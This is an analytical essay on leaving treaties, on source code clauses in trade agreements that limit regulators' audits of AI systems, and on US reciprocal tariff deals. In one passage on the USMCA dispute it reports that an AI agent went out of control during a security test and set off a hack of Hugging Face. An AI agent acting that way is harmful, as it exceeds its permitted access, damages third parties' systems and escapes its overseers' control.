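The Paris climate agreement took much longer to leave. No state could withdraw in the first three years, and after that it had to give at least a year's notice (Huikuri 2023). President Donald Trump announced the US exit on June 1, 2017, but it took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election, which Trump lost. Joe Biden's administration rejoined, so the country was out for just 107 days. If the agreement had instead had the missile treaty's six-month notice period, the United States could have been out for more than three years. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year waiting period had already expired, so the United States was able to leave a year later.

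No other country followed the United States out. Sabrina Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that such exits leave public support in other countries largely intact and are unlikely to start a chain of withdrawals.

The second US exit from the Paris agreement was part of a much wider retreat. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of US membership in every intergovernmental organization (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, and Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN climate convention under which the Paris agreement was made. It is too soon to measure the effects of these exits on the United States, and older data may not predict them well, because no state has left so many bodies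 at once.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 is the clearest example of a treaty that is hard to leave. It protects foreign investors in oil, gas and electricity, and lets them sue governments before international tribunals. A state can leave on a year's notice, which is ordinary, but Huikuri notes that the treaty then protects existing investments for another 20 years under a *survival clause*. Many bilateral investment treaties also have survival clauses, usually lasting 10, 15 or 20 years.

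Italy left on January 1, 2016, so the treaty's survival clause protects investments made there before that date until 2036. Rockhopper, a British company, held an interest in an oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Days before the exit took effect, the Italian parliament restored a ban on new oil and gas projects within 12 nautical miles of the shore. On January 29, four weeks after the exit, the government rejected Rockhopper's application to start production. The company filed its claim in 2017, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. Without the survival clause, Italy's exit would probably have prevented a claim over that refusal.

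Britain was still an EU member, and Italy first argued that an investor from one EU country could not use the treaty to sue another. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2019. On August 23, 2022, it ruled that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the company, according to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc v. Italian Republic*. Rockhopper (2025) told its shareholders that the ruling was unanimous and entitled the company to €190 million plus interest from the date of the refusal.

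On June 2, 2025, a review committee annulled the whole award against Italy because one arbitrator had failed to disclose a matter that raised justifiable doubts about the tribunal's independence (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The flaw was procedural, so the annulment did not settle whether Italy owed compensation for its ban. Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and was due €31 million under the policy. It has since started a new case, according to *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organization. By April 2026 the case had a new tribunal, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026). Italy owes nothing under the old award, but ten years after leaving the treaty it was defending the same claim again.

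Unlike most exit costs, a survival clause takes away much of what a state would gain by leaving, because the treaty keeps applying for years afterwards. Suppose a treaty does the same damage to a government every year forever, and the total damage has a present value of 30 at an interest rate of 5%. The government would pay up to 30 for an exit that ended the damage immediately. If the treaty keeps applying for 20 years after the exit, leaving prevents only the later damage, which has a present value of about 11, so the government should stay if leaving costs more than that. This calculation overstates the effect somewhat, because the clause covers only investments made before the exit, and some of those will close within 20 years.

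Other governments have since left anyway. France, Germany and Poland withdrew in December 2023, Britain in April 2025 and the EU in June 2025. Leaving has an immediate benefit because new investments no longer get the treaty's protection, but the survival clause will apply to earlier investments until at least 2043.

States can cancel a survival clause by agreement. In 2020, 23 EU members signed a treaty that ended the investment treaties between them and their survival clauses. Cancelling the Energy Charter Treaty's clause is harder because that treaty has parties outside the EU that have not agreed to give up their investors' rights. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that investors from one member state cannot use the treaty to sue another, but arbitrators do not answer to that court and have often disagreed.

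### Whether treaties can bind powerful states

One could object, citing the American exits, that treaties can lock in only weak states. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organization. It often gained something by leaving. In the 1970s and 1980s it left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press their members for changes, and later rejoined both. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the World Trade Organization, whose agreements came as a single package. Helfer writes that this forced developing countries to accept all of them, including obligations that favoured American and European interests.

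The objection is largely right about treaties enforced only by other governments' disapproval. It is weaker where the exit terms cause delay, as they did under the Paris agreement, or where private investors can enforce the treaty. The survival clause bound even Italy, one of the world's largest economies. Levin and Kobayashi (2022), in *The art of uncommitment*, conclude that leaving an alliance in peacetime will often lose an American leader political support at home, especially if experts oppose it or the ally seems loyal. Leaving a trade agreement that covers source code is unlikely to provoke voters in the same way, though exporters would object to losing its tariff terms.

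When a powerful state leaves a multilateral treaty, the remaining members are still bound to one another. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that losing one member can make no difference to how long an organization lasts, while several departures raise the risk that it will dissolve. When a regional power left, the organization sometimes reformed or became more resilient. An AI treaty could therefore lose the country with the most advanced AI and still restrict countries that have much less of it.

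For smaller states, the main danger is that some parties lose much more than others by leaving the same treaty. In the example of the source code promise, signing was worth 7 on average to a government that would lose 5 by leaving, but only 2 to one that would lose 30 or more. Two governments could therefore agree completely about AI and still reasonably differ about whether to sign. The government that would lose less by leaving can also threaten to leave, as the United States can while it refuses to extend its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

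Small states do leave treaties when they care enough about the subject. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries left human rights treaties after rulings that in effect abolished the death penalty there. Bolivia withdrew from the convention that established the World Bank's arbitration centre in 2007, and Ecuador did so in 2010. Sometimes a larger neighbour presses them to leave. In the 2000s the EU demanded that countries hoping to join it renounce their investment treaties with the United States, though it later settled for removing the provisions that conflicted with EU law.

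A small state has the most bargaining power over exit before it signs. Since Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties agree to partial withdrawal, the state could ask for the right to leave a digital trade chapter and keep the rest of the agreement. It could also refuse a survival clause, which keeps obligations in force after withdrawal, or ask for a shorter survival period. A large partner that can already leave with little loss gains little from such terms and will probably want something in exchange.

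## Trade clauses that restrict government access to source code

A state that wants to keep its choices on AI open should look closely at the *source code clause* before signing a digital trade chapter. This clause, which Canada accepted in Article 19.16, bans governments from demanding foreign firms' source code, the human-readable text of a program. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) explains that software firms rely mainly on secrecy to protect their code because copyright covers the wording of a program but not the ideas behind it, patents expire, and some machine learning methods may be too abstract to patent.

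### How the clause spread and widened

Negotiators introduced the clause to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over their technology as a condition of doing business, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The template was Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States and eleven other countries signed in February 2016. The United States withdrew a year later. The other countries suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had requested, but kept the source code clause. It took effect in December 2018 as part of the renamed Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP).

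The original clause protected only mass-market software and left out software for critical infrastructure such as power grids. It had very few *carve-outs*, which are treaty exceptions that permit certain government measures. A government could order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but it had no right to read the code first, so a regulator would struggle to know what to change.

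In 2018 the United States, Mexico and Canada dropped the limits on mass-market and infrastructure software from their own agreement (USMCA) and extended the protection to algorithms "expressed in" the code. In return, they let regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation or similar proceeding. Britain and the EU widened the ban again in 2020. Their clause, reproduced in *Digital Trade Rulez* from the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, bars each side from requiring code for any purpose except those it lists. Britain's agreement with India, in the UK government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, has the same structure but much wider exceptions. Some of these depend on *conformity assessment bodies*, organisations that check whether products meet legal requirements.

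| Agreement and status | What it protects | What governments may not do | Main carve-outs | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17; in force since December 2018 | Source code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Require transfer or access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Orders to change code so that it complies with the law; commercial contracts | General review at least every five years |
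| USMCA, Article 19.16; in force since July 2020 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Same as CPTPP | Demands by regulators and courts for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Annual, since the United States declined to renew the agreement in July 2026 |
| EU-UK, Article 207; in force since May 2021 | Source code | Require transfer or access for any purpose | Courts; competition authorities; regulators protecting the safety of users online; general exceptions for certification | General review after five years, then every five years |
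| UK-India, Article 12.15; signed in July 2025, not in force in May 2026 | Source code and algorithms embedded in it | Require transfer or access for any purpose | Regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies, for investigations, inspections, examinations and enforcement | Within five years of entry into force |
| EU-India, Article 9.9; not yet signed | Source code | Require transfer or access as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Regulators, courts and conformity assessment bodies, even as a condition of sale; competition rules; critical infrastructure | Within five years of entry into force |

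Britain and India still had domestic procedures to complete in May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK-India CETA chapter 12*. India and the EU plan to sign their free trade agreement on December 16, 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit* (2026). The text is not final until they sign.

Britain and India must review whether the rules in their digital trade chapter are still relevant, and a subcommittee may recommend changes. India and the EU have promised only to reassess whether to add provisions, including on the free flow of data. Kushe hopes India will use the EU review to win the right to audit algorithms, but the EU could also use it to ask India for more commitments.

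A country that negotiates better exceptions in a new treaty is still bound by its older treaties. Britain joined CPTPP in December 2024, nine years after negotiators finished the text. It accepted a clause with no right to inspect code, although it was already writing that right into its own agreements. A law on testing AI normally applies to every supplier, so the strictest clause a country has signed tends to limit what it can require of all of them. Britain could in theory demand code from Indian companies and not from Australian ones, but a safety test that depends on who owns the product would be hard to defend.

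### A testing law, step by step

Suppose a country requires every high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks hospital patients for treatment, to pass a laboratory test before anyone can sell it. A foreign company refuses and persuades its own government to complain that the law breaches a source code clause.

The complaint should fail if the laboratory never asks for code, as in a *black-box* test, where the tester sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. The Blavatnik School of Government worries that even this could be a breach, because testers usually reach an AI system through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other software exchange data with the system and is itself made of code. That reading looks strained, because the tester uses the API's code without seeing it.

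Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, and "access to source code" ordinarily means being able to read it. Negotiators could still remove doubt about whether the clause covers APIs by stating that it does not, as the Blavatnik School of Government recommends.

However, auditors may need more than black-box tests. They may also need to see a model's inner workings, the code and data behind it, and the results of the company's own tests. More access lets them assess the system more thoroughly, and a superficial audit can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Nobody yet knows how much access a proper audit of the most capable models requires. A source code clause therefore limits access before auditors know what they need, which is the main reason to suspect it is premature.

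Much of a modern AI system's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that developers set by training the model on data. Treaties generally don't define "source code", and computer scientists haven't settled on a definition either. The Blavatnik School of Government points out that people often call machine learning models "code" too, since a computer can execute them, so a tribunal might extend a source code clause to algorithms, training data and other components.

 

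A narrower reading of "source code" that excludes model weights has better support, because programmers do not write weights and cannot read them as instructions. People who work on these rules also tend to list weights separately. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes draft EU rules that would let the European Commission inspect "source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure". The USMCA clause covers algorithms, but only those expressed in source code, and developers store weights in separate files. Training data is even further from the ordinary meaning of "source code".

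The clause restricts audits of large AI models less than its critics fear if it doesn't cover weights and training data. It matters more for older kinds of software, such as many credit-scoring programs, in which programmers wrote the decision rules themselves. Kushe adds that auditors need records of how a system behaved as well as its code. Kushe also notes that companies update some systems so often that regulators must first define which version they are auditing.

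If the laboratory does demand source code, the law makes access to that code a condition of sale and so breaches the clause unless an exception applies. CPTPP has no exception for inspection. The country's best defense under that agreement would be to show that the hospital software is made to order, because the clause covers only mass-market software.

The USMCA carve-out could be read as covering routine tests of every product in a category, or only case-by-case access. "Inspection" and "examination" naturally describe a product test, and each test concerns one identifiable product, which supports the broader reading. But the word "specific" would add little if every product in a category qualified automatically, and the other items in the list, such as enforcement actions and court cases, all concern a particular matter. Critics cited by the Blavatnik School of Government read the American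 texts as allowing access only case by case, with no room for checks before sale. A cautious regulator could open a separate examination of each system and record its reasons for wanting the code, which would be slower but easier to defend.

Newer agreements leave more room for the testing law. The agreement between Britain and India omits the word "specific" and includes designated conformity assessment bodies. The agreement between India and the EU allows code inspections even as a condition of sale. The World Trade Institute's *Australia - EU FTA* (2026) contains a clause that lets authorities see code "at any time" for inspections and investigations, including to enforce rules against bias.

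Kushe thinks India got a worse deal from the EU than from Britain. The British text has one footnote on "algorithmic accountability" and another that leaves ordinary prose descriptions of an algorithm unprotected. Kushe's view seems too harsh on the EU text. The accountability footnote applies only to investigations, inspections and similar proceedings, so it gives regulators no general power to audit. The EU text does not mention algorithms, so a company would struggle to argue that the clause protects more than the code itself.

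The result may also depend on who runs the laboratory. The USMCA carve-out covers code that companies give to a regulatory body, so a law that relied on private auditors could breach the agreement even if the same law would comply using a public laboratory. The carve-out in the India-EU agreement covers private bodies that exercise powers delegated by the government. None of these carve-outs clearly helps a trade union or consumer group that wants to examine a system before an employer or shop uses it. Most digital trade chapters exclude government purchasing, so they do not apply when a public hospital is the buyer, although the source code clause may still protect a supplier further down the chain.

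A country whose measure falls outside the carve-outs can turn to the treaty's general exceptions. These usually follow Article XIV of the WTO's services agreement, which permits measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or life and health. A tribunal would ask whether the government could reasonably have used a measure that restricts trade less, and whether it applied its measure in an arbitrarily discriminatory way. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States failed to show that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

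For the hospital software, the complaining government would argue that black-box tests restrict trade less than access to code. The country would have to show that those tests miss dangerous faults. Legal scholars quoted by the Blavatnik School of Government advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional, high-risk cases. A law that started with documents and black-box tests, and required code only when they left serious doubt, would have a much better chance of surviving the challenge than one that required code from everyone. The security exception could be more useful for a system that might help someone build a weapon, since under USMCA it covers measures that a government itself considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

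### The American reversal and the WTO text

The United States promoted source code clauses for years and proposed one in talks on electronic commerce among a group of WTO members. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for that proposal, and for others on data flows and the location of servers, saying they would leave too little room to regulate technology. Mahusin and Prilliadi note that the text the remaining participants settled on in July 2024 contains no binding rule on source code.

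New Zealand had already reconsidered source code clauses. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the government has breached its founding treaty with the Māori, found that the electronic commerce rules in the CPTPP posed significant risks to Māori interests and that the agreement's exceptions did not do enough to reduce those risks. One concern was that designers might build biased assumptions into algorithms. New Zealand stopped negotiating source code clauses, and its later trade agreement with Britain has none.

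Both governments could easily drop source-code clauses they had not yet signed, but New Zealand is still bound by Article 14.17 and the United States by Article 19.16, which they had signed. New Zealand's position is close to the danger that critics of early commitment describe, but it is not full lock-in, because most other CPTPP members still appear to want the clause. Britain, the EU, Australia, Singapore and Japan all continued to sign new source-code clauses after 2023. American policy has since shifted again, and the bilateral tariff deals the United States has concluded since 2025 include digital commitments.

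### The ASEAN agreement

The newest agreement is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the eleven-country Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on November 14, 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that it is legally binding, sets common rules on subjects including digital trade, data flows and AI, and takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. Countries that are ready can start particular projects while others join later.

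Singapore's trade ministry says the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement covers AI and source code protection (Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*), but that description does not specify what regulators may still demand. Governments had not published the full text when negotiations ended in May, according to the British industry group techUK in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. techUK also expected the agreement to leave members considerable freedom over sensitive domestic policies.

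Before the text was final, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), expected the provisions on AI to focus on training and cooperation instead of enforceable standards, because most members had no AI laws. It expected the source code rule to follow the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement from 2020, with an added security exception that governments could invoke without challenge. That agreement only lists source code as a subject for dialogue, so a rule modeled on it would restrict regulators very little.

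Mahusin and Prilliadi made a firmer recommendation, to ban forced disclosure but clearly preserve regulators' access before and after a product goes on sale. They cited the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, which allows access at both stages. Several ASEAN members have laws that a carelessly drafted ban could affect. Indonesia requires suppliers of customised public-sector software to hand over the code or deposit it with a third party. In Malaysia, criminal investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data, including source code where necessary. Thailand lets government agencies disclose trade secrets when public health or safety requires it.

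Even if the ASEAN text gave governments broad access to source code, Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam would have less freedom than other members. They also belong to CPTPP, whose older source code clause would still limit what they can require from companies in Japan, Canada and the other CPTPP countries.

### The dispute over the USMCA clause

The USMCA clause became a political issue in Washington in 2026 because the three governments were reviewing the agreement. On July 22 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the US Trade Representative. She accused large technology companies of lobbying for stronger secrecy and asked for a revised agreement that would "eliminate source code secrecy provisions", according to The Express Tribune's *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). She also wanted regulators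 across the region to be able to get key information about AI models without opening a formal investigation.

Deleting the source code clause would keep more options open than adopting a treaty rule that guarantees access, because each government could decide for itself how much access to require. A guarantee would be a new commitment, made while nobody is sure how much access auditors need, and it could also turn out to be wrong.

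Warren's letter argued that AI threatens American families and that the risks cross borders. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had gone out of control during a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident supports the case for oversight but does not show that reading source code would have prevented it. The clause also protects only software owned by someone from another member country, so it does not stop American regulators from demanding code from American companies, which build most of the leading models in the region. It restricts Canada and Mexico much more, because they import those models.

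The industry argues that forced disclosure exposes trade secrets. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, told the Trade Representative that forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" threatened the cross-border supply of AI services. Another trade group urged the government to resist demands by China and other countries for source code.

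This concern is important because a leak can't be undone. A company can't make a competitor forget its code, and a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. A leak of model weights is even more serious, since a thief may be able to run the model. Every government office that holds a copy is another target for hackers.

But a regulator does not need its own copy of source code to inspect it. Mahusin and Prilliadi distinguish access from disclosure, and describe secure government systems, deposits with a third party and inspections at a company's premises. All the newer clauses already require safeguards against leaks. The argument about China is an even weaker defence of USMCA, because China is not a party to that agreement. The Blavatnik School of Government found little evidence that source code clauses protect companies from forced disclosure, partly because the governments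 that force disclosure have not signed them.

It proposes relying on trade secret law instead. WTO rules already require members to protect confidential business information, and a treaty could strengthen that protection while stating that safety inspections are legitimate. Companies could then enforce their rights themselves, whereas normally only governments can bring complaints under a source code clause. But companies would depend on foreign courts, whose reliability many exporters doubt.

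The industry's proposal to add weights and training data to Article 19.16 could matter more than the current clause. If the three governments adopted it and kept the narrow exception, they would block access to the information that auditors of large AI models are most likely to need.

### What the clauses have changed so far

Supporters of these clauses can reply that the carve-outs are sufficient and that few or no disputes have arisen. If a government wants to inspect code before sale, the claim that the carve-outs are sufficient is reasonable for the agreement between India and the EU, doubtful for USMCA and wrong for CPTPP. The European digital rights group EDRi (2025) argues that the bans obstruct software oversight even where carve-outs allow access in theory.

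No government appears to have brought a formal dispute under a source code clause. That is some evidence that the clauses do little harm, but few countries have yet passed laws that would test them. Governments may also adjust their laws in advance to avoid a breach, as the EU did.

In January 2021 law professor Kristina Irion, who later obtained the Commission's internal documents, presented a study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. The study concluded that the EU's position on source code in trade talks limited the bloc's ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). The Commission was then drafting its AI Act, and the EU's trade agreement with Britain had applied for less than a month.

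In a note on April 9, the Commission's trade department asked the officials drafting the Act for more changes to match the agreement with Britain, beyond those they had already made to the requirements on technical documentation. According to a Euractiv report quoted in Most Favoured Nation, the department wanted to delete a reference to "full" access to source code for independent auditors, and to limit their access to checking whether a high-risk system met the rules. It also asked for a similar deletion in the powers of the public authorities that police products on the market, and for confidentiality duties on both groups. The Commission made all these changes before it published the draft later that month.

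This is good evidence that a source code clause changed an AI rule, because the officials gave the trade agreement as their reason. But the change was modest. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 still lets authorities see the code of a high-risk system if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The draft rules of March 2026 would also give the Commission access to the code and weights of general-purpose models. The Blavatnik School of Government writes that the EU "had to reduce the scope of its regulatory ambitions", which is a stronger claim than the documents support. They record the trade department's reading of the agreement, and no tribunal has ruled on whether "full" access would have breached it. Lawmakers might also have added the same limits later for other reasons.

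Similar cases would be hard to find. In 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked the European Commission for its trade department's correspondence on the AI Act. The Commission withheld two documents and parts of two others, fearing that publication would weaken its position in the WTO talks and other trade negotiations. It released more of them in September 2024, after the Act had become law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*. A ministry that decides not to propose a testing requirement may leave no documents to request.

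## Bilateral deals enforced by the threat of tariffs

Since 2025 the United States has concluded a series of trade deals called *Agreements on Reciprocal Trade* (ARTs). A partner country makes commitments on subjects from cheese names to export controls, and the United States charges a lower tariff on that country's goods than it had threatened. Under an ordinary trade agreement, a government accused of breaking the source code clause can defend itself before a panel of arbitrators, but the ARTs have no such panel.

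The technology industry group CCIA counted ten of these agreements by August 18, 2026, in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). The partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. American deals with the EU, India, South Korea and Britain are looser frameworks for later talks. The finished agreements more closely resemble traditional US trade agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, but they work very differently when one side breaks a promise.

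### Enforcement without a tribunal

Under USMCA, a panel decides whether a party has broken the agreement, and the winner may withdraw benefits only in proportion to the harm. The US deal with Malaysia, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), lets each party decide for itself whether the other has complied. A dissatisfied party may "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law", though it should consult the other side first "when practicable".

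Malaysia formally has the same right, but the threat mainly puts pressure on Malaysia, because losing sales in the United States would hurt it far more than the reverse would hurt the United States. Complying does not guarantee Malaysia the lower tariff, because the agreement lets both parties add tariffs to remedy unfair trade, to protect their security or "for other similar reasons".

Bangladesh accepted harsher terms. Article 6.4 of its agreement, published in the World Trade Institute's *Bangladesh* (2026), gives a specific remedy only to the United States. If consultations fail, the United States may restore the 37% tariff rate from an executive order of April 2, 2025, on "certain or all imports from Bangladesh". The Bangladeshi research network SANEM (2026) calls the enforcement and termination terms a strong unilateral lever for the United States. *Bangladesh must comply with 131 conditions,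 US with only 6*, in the newspaper Prothom Alo, counts each side's obligations, but the count gives trivial and major duties the same weight.

Suppose Bangladesh requires companies to submit AI models for testing before selling them. An American developer complains to the US Trade Representative, who asks for consultations and then concludes that the law breaks the agreement. Bangladesh may have a good argument that an exception covers its law, but no independent body will hear it. The United States can then put the tariff on Bangladeshi shirts. Garment exporters, who have nothing to do with AI, would lose sales and press their government to drop the test.

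### The clauses that bear on AI

All ten agreements forbid discrimination against American digital products, and nine also mention digital services. A law that named American companies would clearly break this promise. It is less clear whether a neutral law would break it by applying only to the largest AI models, most of whose developers are American. The Malaysian agreement bans digital taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact" but omits those words from its general rule on digital services, which suggests that the general rule is narrower. A tribunal might accept that argument, but under an ART the United States makes its own judgement. A footnote also preserves Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but the Indonesian and Bangladeshi versions of the article have no such footnote.

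The source code clauses largely copy USMCA's exception for a specific investigation or similar proceeding, but the ban itself is wider. Malaysia may not require Americans to provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Model weights are probably not source code, but they could easily count as proprietary knowledge. The exception mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it, so on a literal reading a regulator could demand the code during an investigation but not the weights. The regulator could answer that an order made during an investigation is not a condition of doing business, but that argument would not justify a law that required access before every sale.

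The deals also cover digital agreements with other countries. Malaysia must consult the United States before it signs a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Indonesia's deal, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), uses "communicate" instead of "consult". Neither word gives the United States a veto. But if either country signs a broader trade agreement that the United States considers a threat to those interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own deal with that country and restore its higher tariffs. Bangladesh faces the same penalty for a digital agreement alone. None of these provisions defines an essential interest.

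| | Malaysia | Bangladesh | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination | Covers US digital services and digitally distributed products | Covers US digital products; a separate article covers services | Covers US digital services and digitally distributed products |
| When regulators may demand source code | Specific investigations and similar proceedings; critical infrastructure; financial safety | Specific investigations and similar proceedings | Specific investigations and similar proceedings |
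| Before a digital agreement that threatens essential US interests | Must consult the United States | No separate duty, but the United States may end the deal if consultations fail | Must communicate with the United States |
| If one side alleges a breach | Either party may act under its own law | The United States may restore its 2025 tariff rate | Either party may act under its own law |
| Notice needed to terminate | 180 days | 60 days | 30 days |

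Rules on product testing may affect AI sooner than any of these clauses do. Bangladesh must accept approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Bangladeshi requirements. That would include a scanner that uses AI to find tumours. Bangladesh saves the cost of repeating the American review, but it gives up the option of a stricter review if such devices turn out to work badly on Bangladeshi patients.

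According to CCIA, Cambodia is the only ART partner that has promised not to adopt new competition rules for digital markets that would restrict American business without good reason. If a few American companies came to dominate Cambodia's market for AI services, its government would have to consider this promise before writing rules for them.

### Malaysia's automatic extension

Article 2.7 of the Malaysian agreement gives the United States any commitment on trade in services that Malaysia "has made or hereafter makes" to another country. The words "has made" cover existing commitments, although CCIA describes the article as a promise about future ones. The United States therefore seems to gain the services commitments that Malaysia made in CPTPP, even though it is not a member. The article exempts Malaysia's commitments to ASEAN, so the United States should not gain those in the new ASEAN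 digital agreement.

Suppose that Malaysia later promises the EU that foreign companies may sell AI medical advice online without opening a local office. American companies would immediately get the same right, and the United States would give nothing new in return. If the advice then harmed patients, Malaysia and the EU might agree to cancel the promise, but the article does not say whether American companies would also lose the right. Malaysia could argue that they would, because the commitment to the EU no longer exists. The United States could answer that Malaysia "has made" the commitment and must still honor it. Malaysia might then have to negotiate separately with the United States to withdraw the right.

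This article also gives Malaysia a reason to promise less to every country. A commitment that seems safe to make to a small partner with few AI companies could be much riskier once it also covers the American AI industry. Bangladesh's agreement does not automatically extend such commitments to the United States, although Bangladesh must not treat American services worse than those of other countries.

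### What American courts did to the deals

On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had led these countries to negotiate. It held that the emergency powers law President Trump had used did not authorise broad tariffs, according to the WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on all trading partners, so countries with an ART faced the same rate as countries without one. For a while, a partner would have lost little by leaving its agreement, even though the text of the agreement had not changed.

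The ruling also weakened the penalty clause in the Bangladeshi agreement, because the executive order mentioned in the clause relied on powers that the court rejected. Bangladesh has accepted that the United States may restore the rate, but this does not give the president the authority to do so under American law. The administration would need another legal basis, such as Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair foreign practices.

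Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in March that the ruling had made his country's agreement null and void (Free Malaysia Today, *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified*, 2026). His remark to reporters did not amount to withdrawal, although some outlets took it that way. The agreement requires written notice, and a decision by one party's court does not by itself cancel an international agreement. CCIA still listed the Malaysian agreement in August.

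Malaysian officials had already given mixed signals about leaving. In November 2025, the Attorney-General's Chambers confirmed that Malaysia could terminate the agreement at any time without American consent (The Vibes, *Attorney-General's Chambers*, 2025). In December, Johari said that Malaysia could not reverse what it had signed but would seek to renegotiate unfair provisions (The Vibes, *ART*, 2025). In February, the ministry told Parliament that the agreement would take effect only after the two governments exchanged written notices (Malay Mail, 2026).

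It is unclear how many of the ten agreements are in force, because each requires both sides to finish their domestic procedures and notify each other, and CCIA's guide does not record who has done so. *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline* (Lopez, 2026) reported that Guatemala's agreement was due to take effect after the temporary tariff ended in late July. In October, Guatemalan businesses were still warning that the country had to reform 20 laws to comply, according to *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (Prensa Libre, 2026).

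Meanwhile, the administration was rebuilding its tariffs under other laws. In June an appeals court let it keep collecting the 10% tariff while lawsuits continued, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). The administration later imposed duties on dozens of trading partners over forced labour in their supply chains. Two small importers challenged those duties in the US trade court in September, arguing that the administration had not properly established its cases, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). A partner deciding whether to keep an ART must therefore guess which American tariffs will survive in court.

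Some governments still think a deal is worth having. On November 17, 2026, nine months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the United States and Thailand announced that they had substantially concluded an ART, but they published no tariff rates. Thailand is one of 16 economies in a Section 301 investigation that could lead to new tariffs, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete' but Publish No Tariff* (2026). Thailand may have had other reasons to negotiate, but its decision suggests that the ruling did not end the tariff threat.

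### Whether AI policy has changed

The agreements record what governments have promised, which is weaker evidence than a change in the law. Malaysia, for instance, agreed to stop requiring American social media platforms and cloud providers to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund. This commitment affects the AI industry because cloud companies run many AI services, but the payment requirement is not a rule about AI safety or use.

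Indonesia is a better place to look for an effect on AI rules. In 2025, its communications ministry was already drafting two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on ethics. Indonesia signed its ART in February 2026. The agreement allows ethical duties that apply equally to all companies, but it would conflict with a regulation that made foreign developers share their technology to operate in Indonesia or required American companies to use local components. It also requires Indonesia to let accredited American bodies test and certify information technology goods.

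If the Indonesian rules turn out mild, that won't prove the United States softened them, because the ministry may never have wanted strict rules and began work before the signing. A draft that lost a requirement after an American objection would be better evidence, as were the European Commission notes that tied edits in the AI Act to the trade agreement with Britain.

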